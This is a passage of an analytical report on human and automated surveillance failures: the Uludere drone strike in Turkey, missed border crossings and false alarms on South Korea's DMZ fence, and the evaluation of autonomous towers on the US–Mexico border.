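| 30 to 40 people with mules | Nobody could identify them one by one | The mules carried loads, nothing looked like a weapon, and the people had come from Turkey earlier that evening |

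In its first explanation of the strike, the army cited the path as its reason. Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, then prime minister, made a similar argument after watching the video. He called the area "a region of terrorism" where nobody lived, bianet reported.

Levent Gök, of the opposition Republican People's Party (CHP), said it was obvious to the naked eye that the people were smugglers. One of his colleagues said he could count the mules as they crossed a stream in single file. The commission's chair, Ayhan Sefer Üstün of the ruling Justice and Development Party (AKP), said that people sometimes looked like black stains and a crowd looked like a single spot, but that he could tell the stains were people or animals once they moved.

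İhsan Şener, the AKP member who led the sub-commission on the strike, argued that the footage seemed to show smugglers only because everyone now knew who had died. He said nobody could have told from the images alone whether they were "terrorists or smugglers". Hindsight may have influenced the opposition members, but his argument does not help the officers who approved the strike. If nobody could tell from the images, the officers were in doubt, and the rule of doubt, to the extent that it binds Turkey as customary law, required them to treat the group as civilians.

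### What the defence company's experts found

The commission asked ASELSAN, a company that makes electronics and radios for the Turkish army, to review the footage. Hürriyet Daily News' *Military industry report details raid* describes the ten-page report by ASELSAN's experts, which lists people, mules and vehicles minute by minute, often with exact numbers. The report records the group "waiting without moving" at 21:03, the first explosion at 21:39, and six people from the village running to the site.

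The newspaper reported that the review had confirmed the images were clear enough to identify the victims as villagers in the smuggling trade, but the details it gives are only counts, movements and times. Gök cited the review as proof that people and pack animals were visible, and drew the conclusion about villagers himself. In *Why Did they not Think of Villagers?*, he told bianet that everyone knew villagers traded across that border, and asked why nobody had considered that these might be villagers. The review is strong evidence of what was on the screen, particularly as ASELSAN had no obvious motive to embarrass the army, its customer. But what the officers should have concluded depends on facts about the border that no video contains.

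The AKP majority adopted its report in March 2013. It found no evidence that the attack was intentional and blamed poor coordination between the army and the intelligence service. Critics called the report a whitewash. The CHP's dissent, which bianet summarised, accused the majority of altering ASELSAN's findings. Its main example was an image from 00:26, nearly three hours after the first bomb. According to the dissent, the majority used the image to suggest that PKK members had been at the scene, although ASELSAN's experts had identified the people in it as villagers on their way to help their children.

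The dissent went further and claimed that the commanders knew the group were smugglers, but believed Hüseyin was hiding among them and bombed them anyway. Local soldiers had told the members that every command had been led to expect him in the group. That testimony is better evidence that the commanders expected Hüseyin than that they knew the others were smugglers. If the CHP was right, though, the officers were mistaken about one man, and they had to weigh the deaths of at least thirty civilians in the column before attacking.

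### What nobody used

Four hours and 19 minutes passed between the first image and the first bomb. For the last hour and 39 minutes, the strike had already been approved, and the group was either walking towards Turkish territory or standing still near the border.

The nearest people who could have identified the group were the gendarmes, the military police who run rural posts in Turkey. One local gendarmerie officer told parliamentarians that he could have told his superiors not to strike if anyone had asked him, according to the blog Turkish Politics in Action (2012). Şener said that officials in the province had not made the decision. Interior Ministry inspectors found that the army had bypassed the interior minister, the head of the gendarmerie and the provincial governor, and that the department assessing the Heron recordings had been negligent, bianet reported.

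A check would have taken one phone call. At 22:21 a villager, Ubeydullah Encü, rang the gendarmerie post in Gülyazı and told its commander that children and mules from the villages were out there. By the CHP's account, telephone records confirm the conversation, and the last bomb fell 70 seconds later. Officials in Ankara could also have checked with the village guards, local men whom the state employed against the PKK. Relatives of 27 of the dead were guards, and one of the dead was a guard himself.

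A patrol on the Turkish side could also have stopped the group and looked in the saddlebags, at some risk if the walkers had been fighters. The villagers were less than an hour from home, and one survivor, Servet Encü, told the Wall Street Journal that he had been phoning the village for advice on avoiding soldiers who might confiscate his cargo. But a gendarmerie commander told the parliamentarians that the army had ordered its forces to pull back the day before.

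The artillery fire might count as a warning, but a poor one, because the villagers could learn from it that the way home was dangerous but not what to do. Their families believed it was meant to block the path. As a result, the villagers stood still in a crowd beside the border at night, which made them an easier target and probably made them look more suspicious. None of the published timelines includes an order to halt or surrender.

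Duran İspir, the lieutenant who controlled the Turkish drone, told the military prosecutor that his unit had taken the people for smugglers from the start. He said he had objected to artillery fire on the group and told a superior his opinion. When the order came, he marked the target with the laser. Ergin, however, reads the prosecutor's decision as showing that officers at every rank who saw the images agreed that they showed terrorists. İspir had an obvious reason to distance himself from the result, so his account needs some caution.

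In 2015 the Justice Initiative for Roboski, a campaign group, published what it described as new documents from the investigation. By its account, several senior officers, including the commanders of the border division and the gendarmerie commandos, had tried to warn that the group under surveillance included smugglers. They gave way, bianet's *Justice Initiative for Roboski* reported, because they assumed the General Staff had secret information. As far as anyone has shown, that information was only the general expectation of a raid. Officers in Ankara could in turn take the lack of a firm objection from the units watching the screen as a sign that the target was sound.

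### The American sighting

In May 2012 the Wall Street Journal revealed the Predator's role, citing American officials and an internal Pentagon assessment. Since 2007 American and Turkish officers had sat side by side in the Combined Intelligence Fusion Cell in Ankara, watching live Predator video. On 28 December the Americans noticed the caravan just inside Iraq, moving towards Turkey. They couldn't tell whether the men, in heavy jackets, were civilians or guerrillas, but the location made them suspicious, so they alerted the Turkish officers.

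American officials told the newspaper that more surveillance from the Predator might have helped to identify the group. The Turkish officers sent the drone away, and the Americans complied, as was standard procedure. "The Turks made the call," a senior defence official said. A former senior American officer added that Turkish officers sometimes chose targets through "guilt by association" with the PKK. These officials had an interest in attributing the decision to Turkey, but the Turkish authorities never claimed that an American had approved the strike. The Journal's account does not make clear whether the Americans passed on their uncertainty along with the sighting. If the Turkish officers received only an alert about a suspicious caravan, they may have treated it as independent support for the raid, even though the Americans had relied on the same clue as they had, the caravan's location.

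The Turkish General Staff replied that one of its own drones had spotted the group first. Erdoğan called the story made up and suggested it was connected to the coming American election. A US defence official nevertheless confirmed to AFP (2012) that drone operators had noticed people and pack animals and passed the information on. The General Staff then gave the Predator footage to the civilian prosecutor in Diyarbakır, with a note that the footage had added nothing to the Turkish video. According to a Turkish newspaper report relayed by bianet, the footage showed villagers moving goods from trucks onto mules. The dispute over who saw the group first matters little here, since both drones had recorded scenes that pointed to trade.

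### How the case ended

The Diyarbakır prosecutor treated the deaths as negligent homicide, placed the file under a secrecy order and held it for a year and a half. In June 2013 he declared he had no jurisdiction and passed it to the military prosecutor of the General Staff, which had approved the strike. Human Rights Watch (2014) noted that Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, had by then called for a prompt and transparent criminal investigation.

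On 7 January 2014 the military prosecutor closed the case against five officers, ruling that they had made an "inevitable" error while carrying out their duty (quoted in Hürriyet Daily News, *Turkish military prosecutors dismiss investigation into Uludere massacre*). That is hard to reconcile with the ruling's own chronology. The officers had hours to decide and a gendarmerie post they could telephone, unlike someone who must act within seconds on a blurred heat image alone. Human Rights Watch had already pointed to the stricter test in the European Convention on Human Rights, which requires states to plan such operations to minimise the risk to life.

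The families lost their objection to the military prosecutor's decision and went to Turkey's Constitutional Court in July 2014. In February 2016 the court rejected the application because a lawyer had filed documents two days late. One judge, Osman Paksüt, dissented, questioning whether his colleagues had applied the deadline too formally. The families, now 281 applicants, then turned to the European Court of Human Rights, which declared their case inadmissible in May 2018 because they had not properly exhausted the remedies available in Turkey. It found that the Constitutional Court's decision was not arbitrary, Kemal Karadag reported for Anadolu Agency.

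A later journal article, *Roboski and procedural rules*, argues that the Constitutional Court broke its own rules. Whether or not the article is right about the deadline, neither court examined whether the officers' reading of the footage was reasonable. The families' lawyers filed a new complaint in Turkey after the failed 2016 coup, citing new evidence, and were still waiting for a result on the tenth anniversary of the strike.

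### From "group at night" to "fighters"

The drones found the group and followed it, and the recordings were clear enough for reviewers to count people and animals. A sharper camera might have settled the argument over the black stains, but the officers' mistake was to conclude that a group on a known route at night were fighters, without considering that smugglers used the route too.

Invented numbers can illustrate how much the missing local knowledge mattered. Suppose that one group in fifty on this path normally belonged to the PKK, and that MİT's warnings made a PKK group ten times as likely. The odds rise from 1:49 to 10:49, a probability of about 17%. If one group in ten normally belonged to the PKK, the same warnings give odds of 10:9, or about 53%. The gendarmes, who saw the daily traffic, were best placed to say which figure was closer. In either case, the officers then had to ask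 whether the video showed anything more common among fighters than among smugglers. Darkness and group size did not distinguish the two, but the loaded mules and the round trip from Turkey made smuggling more likely.

Someone who started watching at 19:16 would see a loaded column moving from Iraq towards the Turkish border, much as an infiltration would look. They would not know, as someone watching since 18:25 would, that these people had left Turkey an hour earlier. An automated tracker that broke the track while the villagers mingled around the trucks would also miss the outward trip, so a cue about the returning group should include the track's history as well as its current heading. The Turkish officers had the whole history and ignored it, which suggests that storing it is not enough.

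No software classified anybody at Uludere, so the case provides no error rate for an automated system and no evidence that one would have made the same mistake. Without MİT's warnings, software would have had no input suggesting that Fehman Hüseyin was coming, and might have labelled the group only "people with pack animals". Software that treated proximity to PKK camps as a sign of hostility could have repeated the officers' inference every night, for every group that used the path. A developer who trained a classifier on the army's past judgments could build in that inference without noticing.

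The case is also famous because it went wrong. Servet Encü had made the trip several times a month since he was a teenager, and the army had let most such trips pass. Nobody has published how many of those trips officers watched on a screen and correctly left alone, or how many PKK groups they recognised by the same signs. Without those counts, one case can't show how often people misread such footage, or whether a machine would misread it less often.

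## South Korea's front-line cameras: alarms that nobody acted on

Between 2020 and 2022, South Korea's top military command, the Joint Chiefs of Staff (JCS), investigated three cases in which a lone civilian crossed between North and South Korea while military cameras were recording. The soldiers saw nothing that needed a response, or did not look, whereas officers at Uludere mistakenly saw an attack in the footage. In 2020 the JCS also measured how often the border equipment raised false alarms.

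### The fence and its sensors

The border is the Military Demarcation Line, which runs through the Demilitarised Zone (DMZ), a strip about 4 kilometres wide. South Korean soldiers guard about 250 kilometres of fence along the zone's southern edge, from positions the army calls general outposts. The military also restricts civilian access to a belt behind the fence. The belt's outer boundary, the Civilian Control Line, lies within 10 kilometres of the border, according to The Korea Times' *Gov't to ease civilian-restricted inter-Korean border boundaries for wider public access* (2026).

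*An Exploratory Study on the Success Factors* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) describes day-and-night cameras that detect and follow moving objects, fence sensors that react when somebody cuts or climbs the fence, and a control system in the command post that shows operators the location and alerts neighbouring and higher units.

The army began the project in 2005 to save troops and because a civilian had slipped into the North and a North Korean soldier had come south. Testers found the equipment unfit for combat use after a pilot in 2006 and 2007, and again in 2012, but the army had a system running on most of the fence by 2016. Yang Nak-gyu, a defence reporter, writes in *Forward Area Modernization System Still Defective* that the military "significantly relaxed" its performance requirements after the failed trials because commanders counted installation as an achievement. Kim and colleagues,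 whose lead author works at the JCS, mention the failed trials but not the relaxed requirements, so that claim rests on Yang's reporting.

### Three crossings

| Crossing | Sensor detections | Alarms | How soldiers read it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2020, north by river | 7 (5 by camera, 2 by thermal device) | None reported | Floating debris | He reached the North in about 75 minutes; the military found out eight days later |
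| February 2021, south by sea | 10, all by camera | 2 | Busy with other tasks, they missed both alarms | Soldiers noticed him after 3 hours and caught him after 6 |
| 1 January 2022, north over the fence | 5 on three cameras, then a thermal device | 1 | "No abnormalities", then a defector coming south | He crossed into the North about 4 hours after the alarm |

The first case involved a 24-year-old man who had earlier defected from the North. At 2:18 a.m. on 18 July 2020 he got out of a taxi on the shore of Ganghwa Island, where a river separates the two countries. A sentry about 200 metres away saw the taxi's lights but neither checked nor reported them, according to Yang's *Captured 7 Times on Military Surveillance Equipment During Defection to North Korea*. The man squeezed past old, damaged bars in a drainage channel, entered the water at 2:46 and drifted north with the current.

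The sentries said they took the shape for floating debris. That was plausible for something small in a river at night, and the JCS accepted that the man was hard to identify on the recordings. But a taxi had stopped beside a guarded shore 28 minutes before the shape appeared. Nobody connected the two because the sentry who saw the taxi had told no one about it.

The inquiry also found a recording fault. Investigators recovered 64 deleted files but not the thermal footage for the night of the crossing, and found three other occasions with neither a recording nor a backup. The JCS dismissed the commander of the marine division responsible and ordered units to inspect their drainage channels.

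Seven months later another man got in through a drain. He left the North in a diving suit and fins at about 7 p.m. on 15 February 2021 and came ashore on the east coast six hours later. According to Daum's *Cameras caught visitor from North, soldiers took longer*, coastal cameras recorded him five times between 1:05 and 1:38 a.m. and raised two alarms, but the soldiers on duty missed both.

He then went through a conduit that was not on any military list and walked south along a main road. Cameras recorded him three more times between 4:12 and 4:14 a.m., but no alarm went off. Soldiers noticed him on a checkpoint camera at 4:16 and took another half hour to tell their commander. A search party caught him at 7:27, and he said he wanted to defect (The Korea Times, *North Korean man caught on CCTV cameras 10 times*, 2021).

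The JCS blamed the guards, who "failed to abide by due procedures", but its own findings point to problems beyond their conduct. The 22nd Infantry Division, which was responsible for this stretch, guarded 30 kilometres of land border and 70 kilometres of coast, while other front-line units guarded 25 to 40 kilometres of land border each. The division had also not carried out the drain inspections that followed the Ganghwa crossing.

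On 1 January 2022, a camera near the Civilian Control Line picked up a man at 12:51 p.m., and the military sent him a warning message but did nothing more. At 6:36 p.m. he climbed the fence and set off an alarm, according to Daum's *N. Korean man redefected unnoticed although military cameras spotted him 5 times*. Six soldiers went to the spot, found no damage to the fence and reported "no abnormalities". Their check could not rule out a crossing, because a man can climb a fence without damaging it.

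Three cameras had filmed him going over the southern fence and into the reeds, and although the images were blurred, they could have shown the soldiers their mistake. But the soldiers who replayed the footage watched the wrong minutes, because the storage server's clock was about four minutes out. Nobody had synchronised it twice a day as the rules required. Yang, in *This Man Was Able to Defect to North Korea*, reported from the JCS inquiry that the head of the battalion's control room then closed the matter without telling the battalion commander.

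### Which way he was going, and why

At 9:17 p.m. a thermal device detected a person inside the DMZ, and the battalion commander mistook him for a North Korean coming south. The man had crossed into North Korea by about 10:49. South Korea's Joint Chiefs of Staff acknowledged that the mistake delayed the effort to stop him, according to NK News' *ROK military initially thought border crosser was fleeing to South Korea*.

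The man's direction mattered because it determined what the soldiers should do. A patrol can wait near the fence for someone coming south, but it has to get between a person going north and the border, and here it had about an hour and a half to do so. The guess that he was coming south had some basis, since the two previous crossers to embarrass the military on the eastern front, in November 2020 and February 2021, had both come south. The military later concluded that this man was the November crosser returning to the North.

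A few minutes of thermal tracking usually show which way a person is walking, though paths wind in rough country. There was better evidence in this case, because somebody had set off an alarm on the southern fence less than three hours earlier. The battalion commander apparently did not know this, because his control room had closed the case without telling him. At Uludere, officers had similarly seen the villagers' outward trip and ignored it. A cue about a person in the DMZ should therefore list recent alarms nearby, including those marked as harmless.

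As far as the JCS established, all three men were civilians who wanted to live on the other side, but no camera could have shown this. The swimmer looked the most like a threat, because a commando might also come ashore at night in a diving suit and crawl through a drain to avoid the fence. The swimmer's reasons became known only when he could speak for himself.

After the January crossing, a thermal device showed four unidentified people on the northern side, and some observers speculated that they had come to meet him. The JCS said there was no sign of espionage and argued from the times and directions of movement that he had not met them. Investigators had days to study the images and could rule out a meeting, but they were unable to determine a motive from the images.

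### A false alarm every four and a half minutes

In the JCS analysis of February to June 2020, each company outpost averaged one false alarm every 4 minutes and 30 seconds. Yang reports that a bird landing on the fence or a strong wind could set one off. At that rate, an outpost would have about 320 false alarms a day, or more than 100 in an eight-hour shift. Checking them at one minute each would take one person five hours and 20 minutes a day. An outpost could not send six soldiers to the fence each time.

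Yang writes that the JCS produced these figures to justify buying a replacement system, which gave it a reason to make the old one look bad. The average also hides the effect of weather, since soldiers probably had long quiet spells on calm days and almost continuous alarms on windy nights.

Even so, the rate is high enough to explain alarm fatigue, people's tendency to respond slowly, carelessly or not at all to alarms that are nearly always false. If someone crossed at every outpost once a year, which is far more often than anyone has reported, about one alarm in 117,000 would be genuine. A soldier could finish his military service without hearing a real one. He could silence every alarm without checking it, save hours of work and almost never be wrong, so his daily experience would not correct the habit.

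After the swimmer's landing, the JCS promised to tighten discipline and add to the surveillance system. A commander can order soldiers to treat each alarm as real, but by the 300th alarm set off by wind that day, they will know that it probably isn't. An order to check every alarm can also lead to checks like the one in 2022, when the six soldiers went to the place, looked at one thing and reported that all was well.

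Of the three failures, alarm fatigue best explains the 2021 landing, though the soldiers who were "busy with other tasks" may simply have been too few. The soldiers in 2022 did go to the fence, so fatigue can at most explain why they expected to find nothing there. The published findings on the July 2020 failure mention no alarm. The sentries had to recognise a man in the water by themselves, as did anyone watching the three recordings of the swimmer on the road that triggered no alarm. The border equipment thus made both kinds of error, raising hundreds of false alarms a day and none for some real people. Lowering its sensitivity would have reduced the false alarms but probably caused it to miss more people.

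Breakdowns made matters worse. The military recorded 2,749 malfunctions and errors in the system between September 2015 and August 2020, an average of 1.5 a day. Unlike a false alarm, a dead camera or broken sensor may produce no signal when someone crosses. Frequent faults also give operators another innocent explanation for an odd signal. In November 2020, the sensors failed to work properly when a man got over the eastern fence, and the JCS invited reporters to an outpost for an explanation, according to Yang's *Analysis Results of Defection Across the Fence Released Today*.

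### Software to tell people from animals

The military's answer is AI image analysis. The old fence sensors react whenever the wire moves, whatever the cause. Software that analyses the camera images could recognise a deer or a swaying branch and suppress the alarm or mark it as minor. It could also raise an alarm when a person appears on camera without touching the fence, as the swimmer did on the road.

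The 22nd Division received the first version of the AI-powered surveillance system. The Defense Acquisition Program Administration (DAPA), the procurement agency, switched it on in January 2025, after it passed a trial in 2023. DefenseMirror's *South Korea Unveils AI-Powered Surveillance System for Army Border Security* (2025) describes more accurate monitoring at night and in bad weather but gives no false-alarm rate from before or after the change. Without one, nobody outside the military can tell how many false alarms an outpost there now gets each day.

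Trials of the full replacement, a 465 billion won project, have produced clearer but discouraging evidence. The project is meant to reduce false alarms by distinguishing people from animals, so that fewer guards are needed. In 2025 three firms tested their systems in the army's 9th Division sector, and all failed. In 2026 two firms tried and both failed, each with more false alarms than the limit allowed, according to 전 (2026), in *GOP 과학화경계 내년 예산 90% 잘려…51억만 사실상 '올스톱'*, a newspaper report on the project's budget.

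The limit was an average of five false alarms a month for each 500 metres of sensors. A company guarding 4 kilometres of fence could therefore expect about 40 a month, or just over one a day. This can't be compared directly with the figure of 320 a day, because DAPA left alarms from animals, wind and rain out of the false-alarm count. It classed them as "unnecessary" instead, on the grounds that a sensor which reacts to a real disturbance is working properly. Yang had blamed the old system's false alarms on birds and wind.

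DAPA's definition suits an engineer looking for defects, but a soldier in the control room takes as long to check an alarm caused by a deer as one caused by a loose cable. Under this definition, a system could have met the limit while sounding alarms all night in a storm, so the trials did not make firms prove the one ability that was supposed to justify the purchase. Both firms still exceeded the limit, which suggests that their basic sensors did not yet work reliably.

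The trials also ran only from June to November, and critics objected that winter performance had not been tested in the field. The swimmer came ashore in February, and the man who climbed the fence did so on New Year's Day.

South Korean officials disagree about what to do next. DAPA is reviewing whether the requirements or the test conditions are too strict, since every bidder has failed them. The National Assembly's defence committee instead wants the requirements rewritten to match conditions in the field. In November 2026 it voted to cut the project's 2027 budget from 50 billion won to about 5 billion. DAPA may be right that no current product can meet the limit. But according to Yang, the military lowered its requirements after the earlier failures, and the system it then installed was the one that gave a false alarm every four and a half minutes.

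Smaller projects continue. In October 2026 IntelliVIX won a 6.2 billion won contract to develop an "AI sentry" meant to detect people and vehicles at 500 metres in fog, rain or snow and support guards' judgement, according to 이데일리's *500m 밖도 잡는다”…인텔리빅스, 방사청 62억원 수주 ‘AI 경계병’ 개발* (2026).

### Fewer soldiers for each alarm

In April 2026 the defence ministry announced plans to cut the troops at guard posts near the DMZ from 22,000 to 6,000 by 2040, according to Stars and Stripes (2026). The software is supposed to make these cuts possible. South Korea has too few young people to keep so many soldiers there for long. Its active forces shrank from about 560,000 in 2019 to 450,000 in 2025, and the defence minister, Ahn Gyu-back, called the old system of lining the fence with soldiers "physically impossible" to maintain.

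The plan would remove 73% of the troops. With the same number of alarms, each remaining soldier would have to handle 3.7 times as many. To keep each soldier's workload at its 2020 level, an outpost's false alarms would have to fall from 320 a day to about 87, and 2020 is a poor standard. The software therefore needs to improve a great deal before the soldiers leave, and it has not done so in the trials so far.

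A good filter could do far more than that. Suppose one removes 98% of false alarms, leaving an outpost with six or seven a day, but also wrongly discards one real person in ten. If soldiers noticed half of the real crossings among 320 alarms a day, but 95% of those that passed the filter, the share they caught would rise from 50% to about 86%, despite the filter's mistakes. The numbers are invented, but they show why fewer alarms can mean fewer misses.

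The tenth of people whom the filter discarded would not be random, because a classifier is most likely to reject shapes that differ from its usual examples, such as a man who crawls or one whose head barely shows above a river. Software could have labelled the man off Ganghwa as debris, as the sentries did, and then no human would have had a chance to disagree. Storing the rejected images and having someone review a sample each week would at least show what the filter discards.

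Troop numbers also affect the response to an alarm. If a third of the troops were on duty at any time and spread evenly along the 250 kilometres of fence, the cut would leave 8 soldiers per kilometre instead of 29, and many of them would have other work. Patrols would take longer to arrive, so operators would need to decide sooner, and with more certainty, which alarms deserved one. Software that only labels a shape "person" would not give them enough to decide. Hwang (2026), in *Army plans new GOP security units as border surveillance shifts toward AI*, reports that from October 2027 the army will create units in two divisions whose only job is to guard the border, where brigades now take turns. This may help, because soldiers who stay longer on one stretch should learn where the deer cross and which sensor rattles in the wind, much as the gendarmes near Uludere knew the smugglers' path.

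They will also have more civilians to deal with. The government plans to move the Civilian Control Line closer to the border from 2027, to an average distance of 6 kilometres, according to CNA's *South Korea to ease civilian restrictions near North Korea border* (2026). This is good for farmers and visitors, but it means the cameras will correctly flag more harmless people behind the fence as a "person". On 1 January 2022, a camera near that line recorded the man nearly six hours before he climbed over, and soldiers warned him but took no further action. As the area gets busier, soldiers will be able to infer less from a single sighting like that one.

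## The autonomous towers on the US–Mexico border

South Korea's army is still waiting for software that can reliably tell a person from a deer. The United States already uses software of this kind along its border with Mexico, where hundreds of towers detect, classify and track whatever moves and alert the Border Patrol.

Police guard this border, and nobody expects an army to attack across it. The people on camera are mostly migrants, smugglers, ranch workers and residents, and an agent who misjudges one of them usually makes an unnecessary trip or a needless arrest. The towers provide evidence about the early steps of surveillance, which are the same on a contested border: whether radar and cameras find a person in rough country, whether software recognises the shape as human, and whether anyone goes to look. They provide no evidence about how well software picks out fighters, because there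 are hardly any to find. American auditors have examined the network repeatedly since 2005 and published much of what they found.

### Counting the towers

CBP runs its towers as one programme, Integrated Surveillance Towers, which absorbed four older programmes in March 2022. Anduril's towers go through the full sequence from radar to camera to classification. Towers from Elbit, an Israeli defence company, pair radar with cameras that can see more than 10 miles "with clear line of sight", according to Defense Daily. General Dynamics' video towers mostly stand near the border fence and carry day and infrared cameras. According to an article defending them in HSToday, a homeland security news site, they traditionally had no radar, so an operator had to find people by watching the video. The fourth group faces Canada. CBP is now adding radars, better cameras and autonomous software to the older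 towers.

Published counts of the towers differ because they cover different things. FedScoop's *DHS moves forward on autonomous surveillance towers at the border* takes its figure from the White House budget proposal for 2027, while EFF maps the towers using public records, satellite images and road trips.

| Source | Towers | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| EFF, January 2026 | 585 | The Mexican border only |
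| GAO, June 2026 | 803 | All US borders, standing towers |
| FedScoop, on the 2027 budget | 890 | Autonomous towers, including 95 still to build |
| GAO, June 2026 | About 2,300 | All US borders, planned by March 2034 |

One sentence in GAO's assessment gives 830 standing towers instead of 803. The lower number is probably right, because 803 plus the 1,497 new towers in the plan is exactly 2,300. That sum works only if the 1,497 include the 175 towers that the assessment lists as not yet delivered by CBP.

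Officials told GAO that the 1,497 new towers were for "coastal and maritime domains", so most of them will watch water. Secondary accounts often place the whole expansion on the Mexican border. For example, Reason's *Homeland Security is spending $1 billion on 'autonomous' border surveillance towers* (2026) says the department is tripling the number of towers there.

The number of towers on land is also still growing. Anduril has supplied more than 350 of its standard towers and in December 2025 won an order for more than 200 longer-range towers, according to Defense Daily's *CBP Awards Anduril $363 Million For Extended Range Surveillance Towers*.

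### A test without a published score

The 2025 tax and spending law that pays for the expansion requires the software to accurately "detect, identify, classify and track items of interest in real time", as Intelligence Community News' *GDIT's autonomous surveillance towers attain CBP certification* summarises it. CBP checks this with what its commissioner, Rodney Scott, called an "autonomy test". He told Congress in spring 2026 that agents and outside validators took part in the test, that four vendors had passed, and that a second round would follow in a month or two. GDIT announced its certification on 22 April.

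FedScoop's account of the hearing doesn't include a pass mark, error rates or a description of the terrain where CBP ran the test. These details matter because a tower might easily tell a lone walker from a cow on a bare plain at noon but fail with thirty people walking single file through brush at night. The result also depends on how many animals the testers included, since software that labels almost everything a person would score well on a test with few cattle.

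CBP's formal requirements, which date from November 2021, contain three key performance parameters, the measures that a programme must meet. GAO lists them as detection, availability and data transmission, so none covers classification. The older towers met all three. A tower could apparently meet them by detecting movement, staying switched on and sending the picture, even if its software then labelled a family as livestock.

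Oversight of the programme has been thin. The programme has run since 2022 without an approved baseline, the cost, schedule and performance goals DHS normally uses to judge a large purchase. In October 2025 the department dissolved the office that supervised such purchases, though officials told GAO that at least one part of it was back by May 2026.

GDIT claims its models do more than the law requires. Its vice president, Mike Wagner, told Defense One that the models could pick out a person with a long rifle or a full backpack, and that their training drew on what people had seen on the border over the past 10 or 20 years. That history probably overrepresents armed smugglers, because agents had much more reason to record the smugglers they caught than the armed ranchers they waved past. It also has no images of people whom nobody noticed, so the models cannot learn from the cases that earlier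 surveillance missed.

### A rifle in Redford

A highway sign outside Redford, Texas, commemorates Esequiel Hernández, an 18-year-old goat herder whom a Marine on a surveillance mission shot and killed in 1997. The Marshall Project reports that an autonomous surveillance tower stands on a hilltop a few miles past the sign.

Software that recognised rifles would probably have labelled him "person with a long rifle". The label would have been correct, but as poor a guide to his intentions as the Marines' own view of the rifle.

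Suppose a tower recognises rifles perfectly and in one month picks out 40 armed people near a village. Two are guarding a load of drugs, and the other 38 are herders, hunters or ranchers. An agent who treats each alert as a threat will be wrong 19 times out of 20. Near another village with two such guards but no armed residents, the agent will be right every time. Asking residents of the first village how many own rifles would warn the agent to expect many alerts about harmless people.

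A microphone would not have shown whether Hernández was aiming at wild dogs or at the Marines, because his two shots would have sounded the same either way.

The tower is unarmed, but an agent who drives out to find "a person with a long rifle" arrives expecting a gunman. A cue such as "person, long object, with a herd of goats" would still warn the agent of a possible gun, but would also prepare them to meet a herder. To produce that cue, the software would have to report the person and the animals together. A classifier that sorts each object separately into person, vehicle or animal might drop the goats as irrelevant.

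### What the records can and cannot measure

CBP has struggled for two decades to determine whether the towers help agents find people. Fifteen years into its plans for a "smart wall", the agency still had not worked out how to measure success, according to *A 10 Million Scarecrow* (2021).

The best-known error rate predates the autonomous towers. It comes from *A Review of Remote Surveillance Technology Along U.S. Land Borders* (2005), a DHS Office of Inspector General audit of cameras and of seismic and magnetic ground sensors, on which the government had spent more than $400 million since 1997. Nextgov's *IG* (2005) reported that about 90% of responses to sensor alerts ended in false alarms. Sensors led to less than 1% of apprehensions on the southwest border, and cameras to 57%. The sensors could not classify what they detected, so the 90% figure is not an estimate of the error rate for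 towers that use computer vision.

The auditors' way of counting is still useful. In a passage that EFF quotes, they complained of "needless investigations of legitimate activity", so they seem to have counted responses to lawful human activity as wasted, along with responses to equipment faults. That reflects an agent's workload better than the South Korean count, which left out animals, wind and rain.

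Later audits found that the agency's records of what the equipment contributed were unreliable. The Los Angeles Times (2014) reported that between October 2010 and June 2013 agents recorded no use of surveillance technology for 87% of apprehensions in the Yuma sector and about 69% in the Tucson sector. Agents did not have to record it, so the towers may have helped in many of those cases. GAO's *Southwest Border Security* (2017) found the opposite error in Texas, where stations in the Rio Grande Valley credited about 500 arrests and seizures in the second half of 2016 to Integrated Fixed Towers, although the sector had none.

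The Border Patrol responded in 2018 with a policy memo, new training and a video, and GAO closed its recommendation. The memo made recording "asset assists" compulsory, which should have improved the figures. But the agency counts an asset assist only when equipment contributes to an arrest or seizure, so even complete records would leave out false alarms and misses. If a tower mistakes a man for a cow, for example, nobody arrests him and the mistake goes unrecorded.

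In *Modeling the Impact of Border-Enforcement Measures*, Treyger, Robbins and colleagues (2020) at the RAND Corporation tried to work around the limits of the records by estimating how many people agents would have apprehended without the equipment. One method compared changes over time in zones that received equipment with changes in zones that did not. The other compared equipped zones with a weighted blend of unequipped zones that had followed a similar trend before the equipment arrived. The researchers studied 27 zones that received Integrated Fixed Towers in five batches between August 2015 and December 2018.

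Apprehensions fell consistently in the zones with fixed towers under both methods. The researchers concluded that some migrants had chosen to cross elsewhere, but cautioned that there were few deployments and that the Border Patrol might have moved agents out of the newly watched zones. Apprehensions seemed to rise in zones with tethered camera balloons, though the evidence was weaker. This rise suggests that the balloons helped agents see more people than they scared off.

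Defense One summarised the study as finding that some towers had hindered agents from apprehending people. RAND's own conclusion is milder, because fewer apprehensions may only mean fewer people to apprehend. Under either interpretation, apprehensions don't measure how well a tower classifies. They fall if migrants stay away, but they could also fall if agents relied on a tower that overlooked people. Distinguishing these causes would require knowing how many people cross, which researchers can only estimate.

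A tower that deters people as intended can put them in danger outside its view. Defense One cites a 2025 study in the journal *Political Geography* which found that people who walked around the surveillance zones lost twice as much water on the way. Coda Story describes a 2019 study in which researchers from the University of Arizona and Earlham College concluded that towers and sensors in southern Arizona had pushed migrants onto more dangerous desert routes.

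### Deaths within range of a tower

Many people have also died within range of the towers. *The U.S. spent billions on border surveillance* (O'Donnell and Guo, 2026) describes the death of José Morales Bernal, who crossed into New Mexico on 8 April 2024, the day before his 32nd birthday, and walked through the desert within range of three new Anduril towers. Landfill workers noticed him before the Border Patrol did. He died of exposure, and his body lay 360 feet (about 110 metres) from the nearest tower.

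His case opens a 15-month investigation by MIT Technology Review and the Times of San Diego, published in September 2026. The reporters compared nearly 4,000 places where human remains were found with the locations of nearly 600 towers. More than 1,050 people died within the advertised range of a tower between 2015 and early 2026, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review investigation finds over 1,050 migrant deaths* (2026). Nearly two-thirds of the towers had at least one death within range. More than 110 of the deaths were within range of the modern autonomous towers that Anduril has built since 2021.

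Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Investigation Maps Migrant Deaths Near Border Surveillance Towers* (2026) describes how the reporters merged EFF's map with records from humanitarian groups and more than a dozen agencies, because nobody had kept the data in one place. Texas leaves death investigations to its counties and does not put the records online, so the reporters sent requests to 17 sheriffs. Fourteen supplied usable records, which ran to more than 4,000 pages and yielded over 1,500 cases. Some counties charged between $300 and $1,300, and some had lost files.

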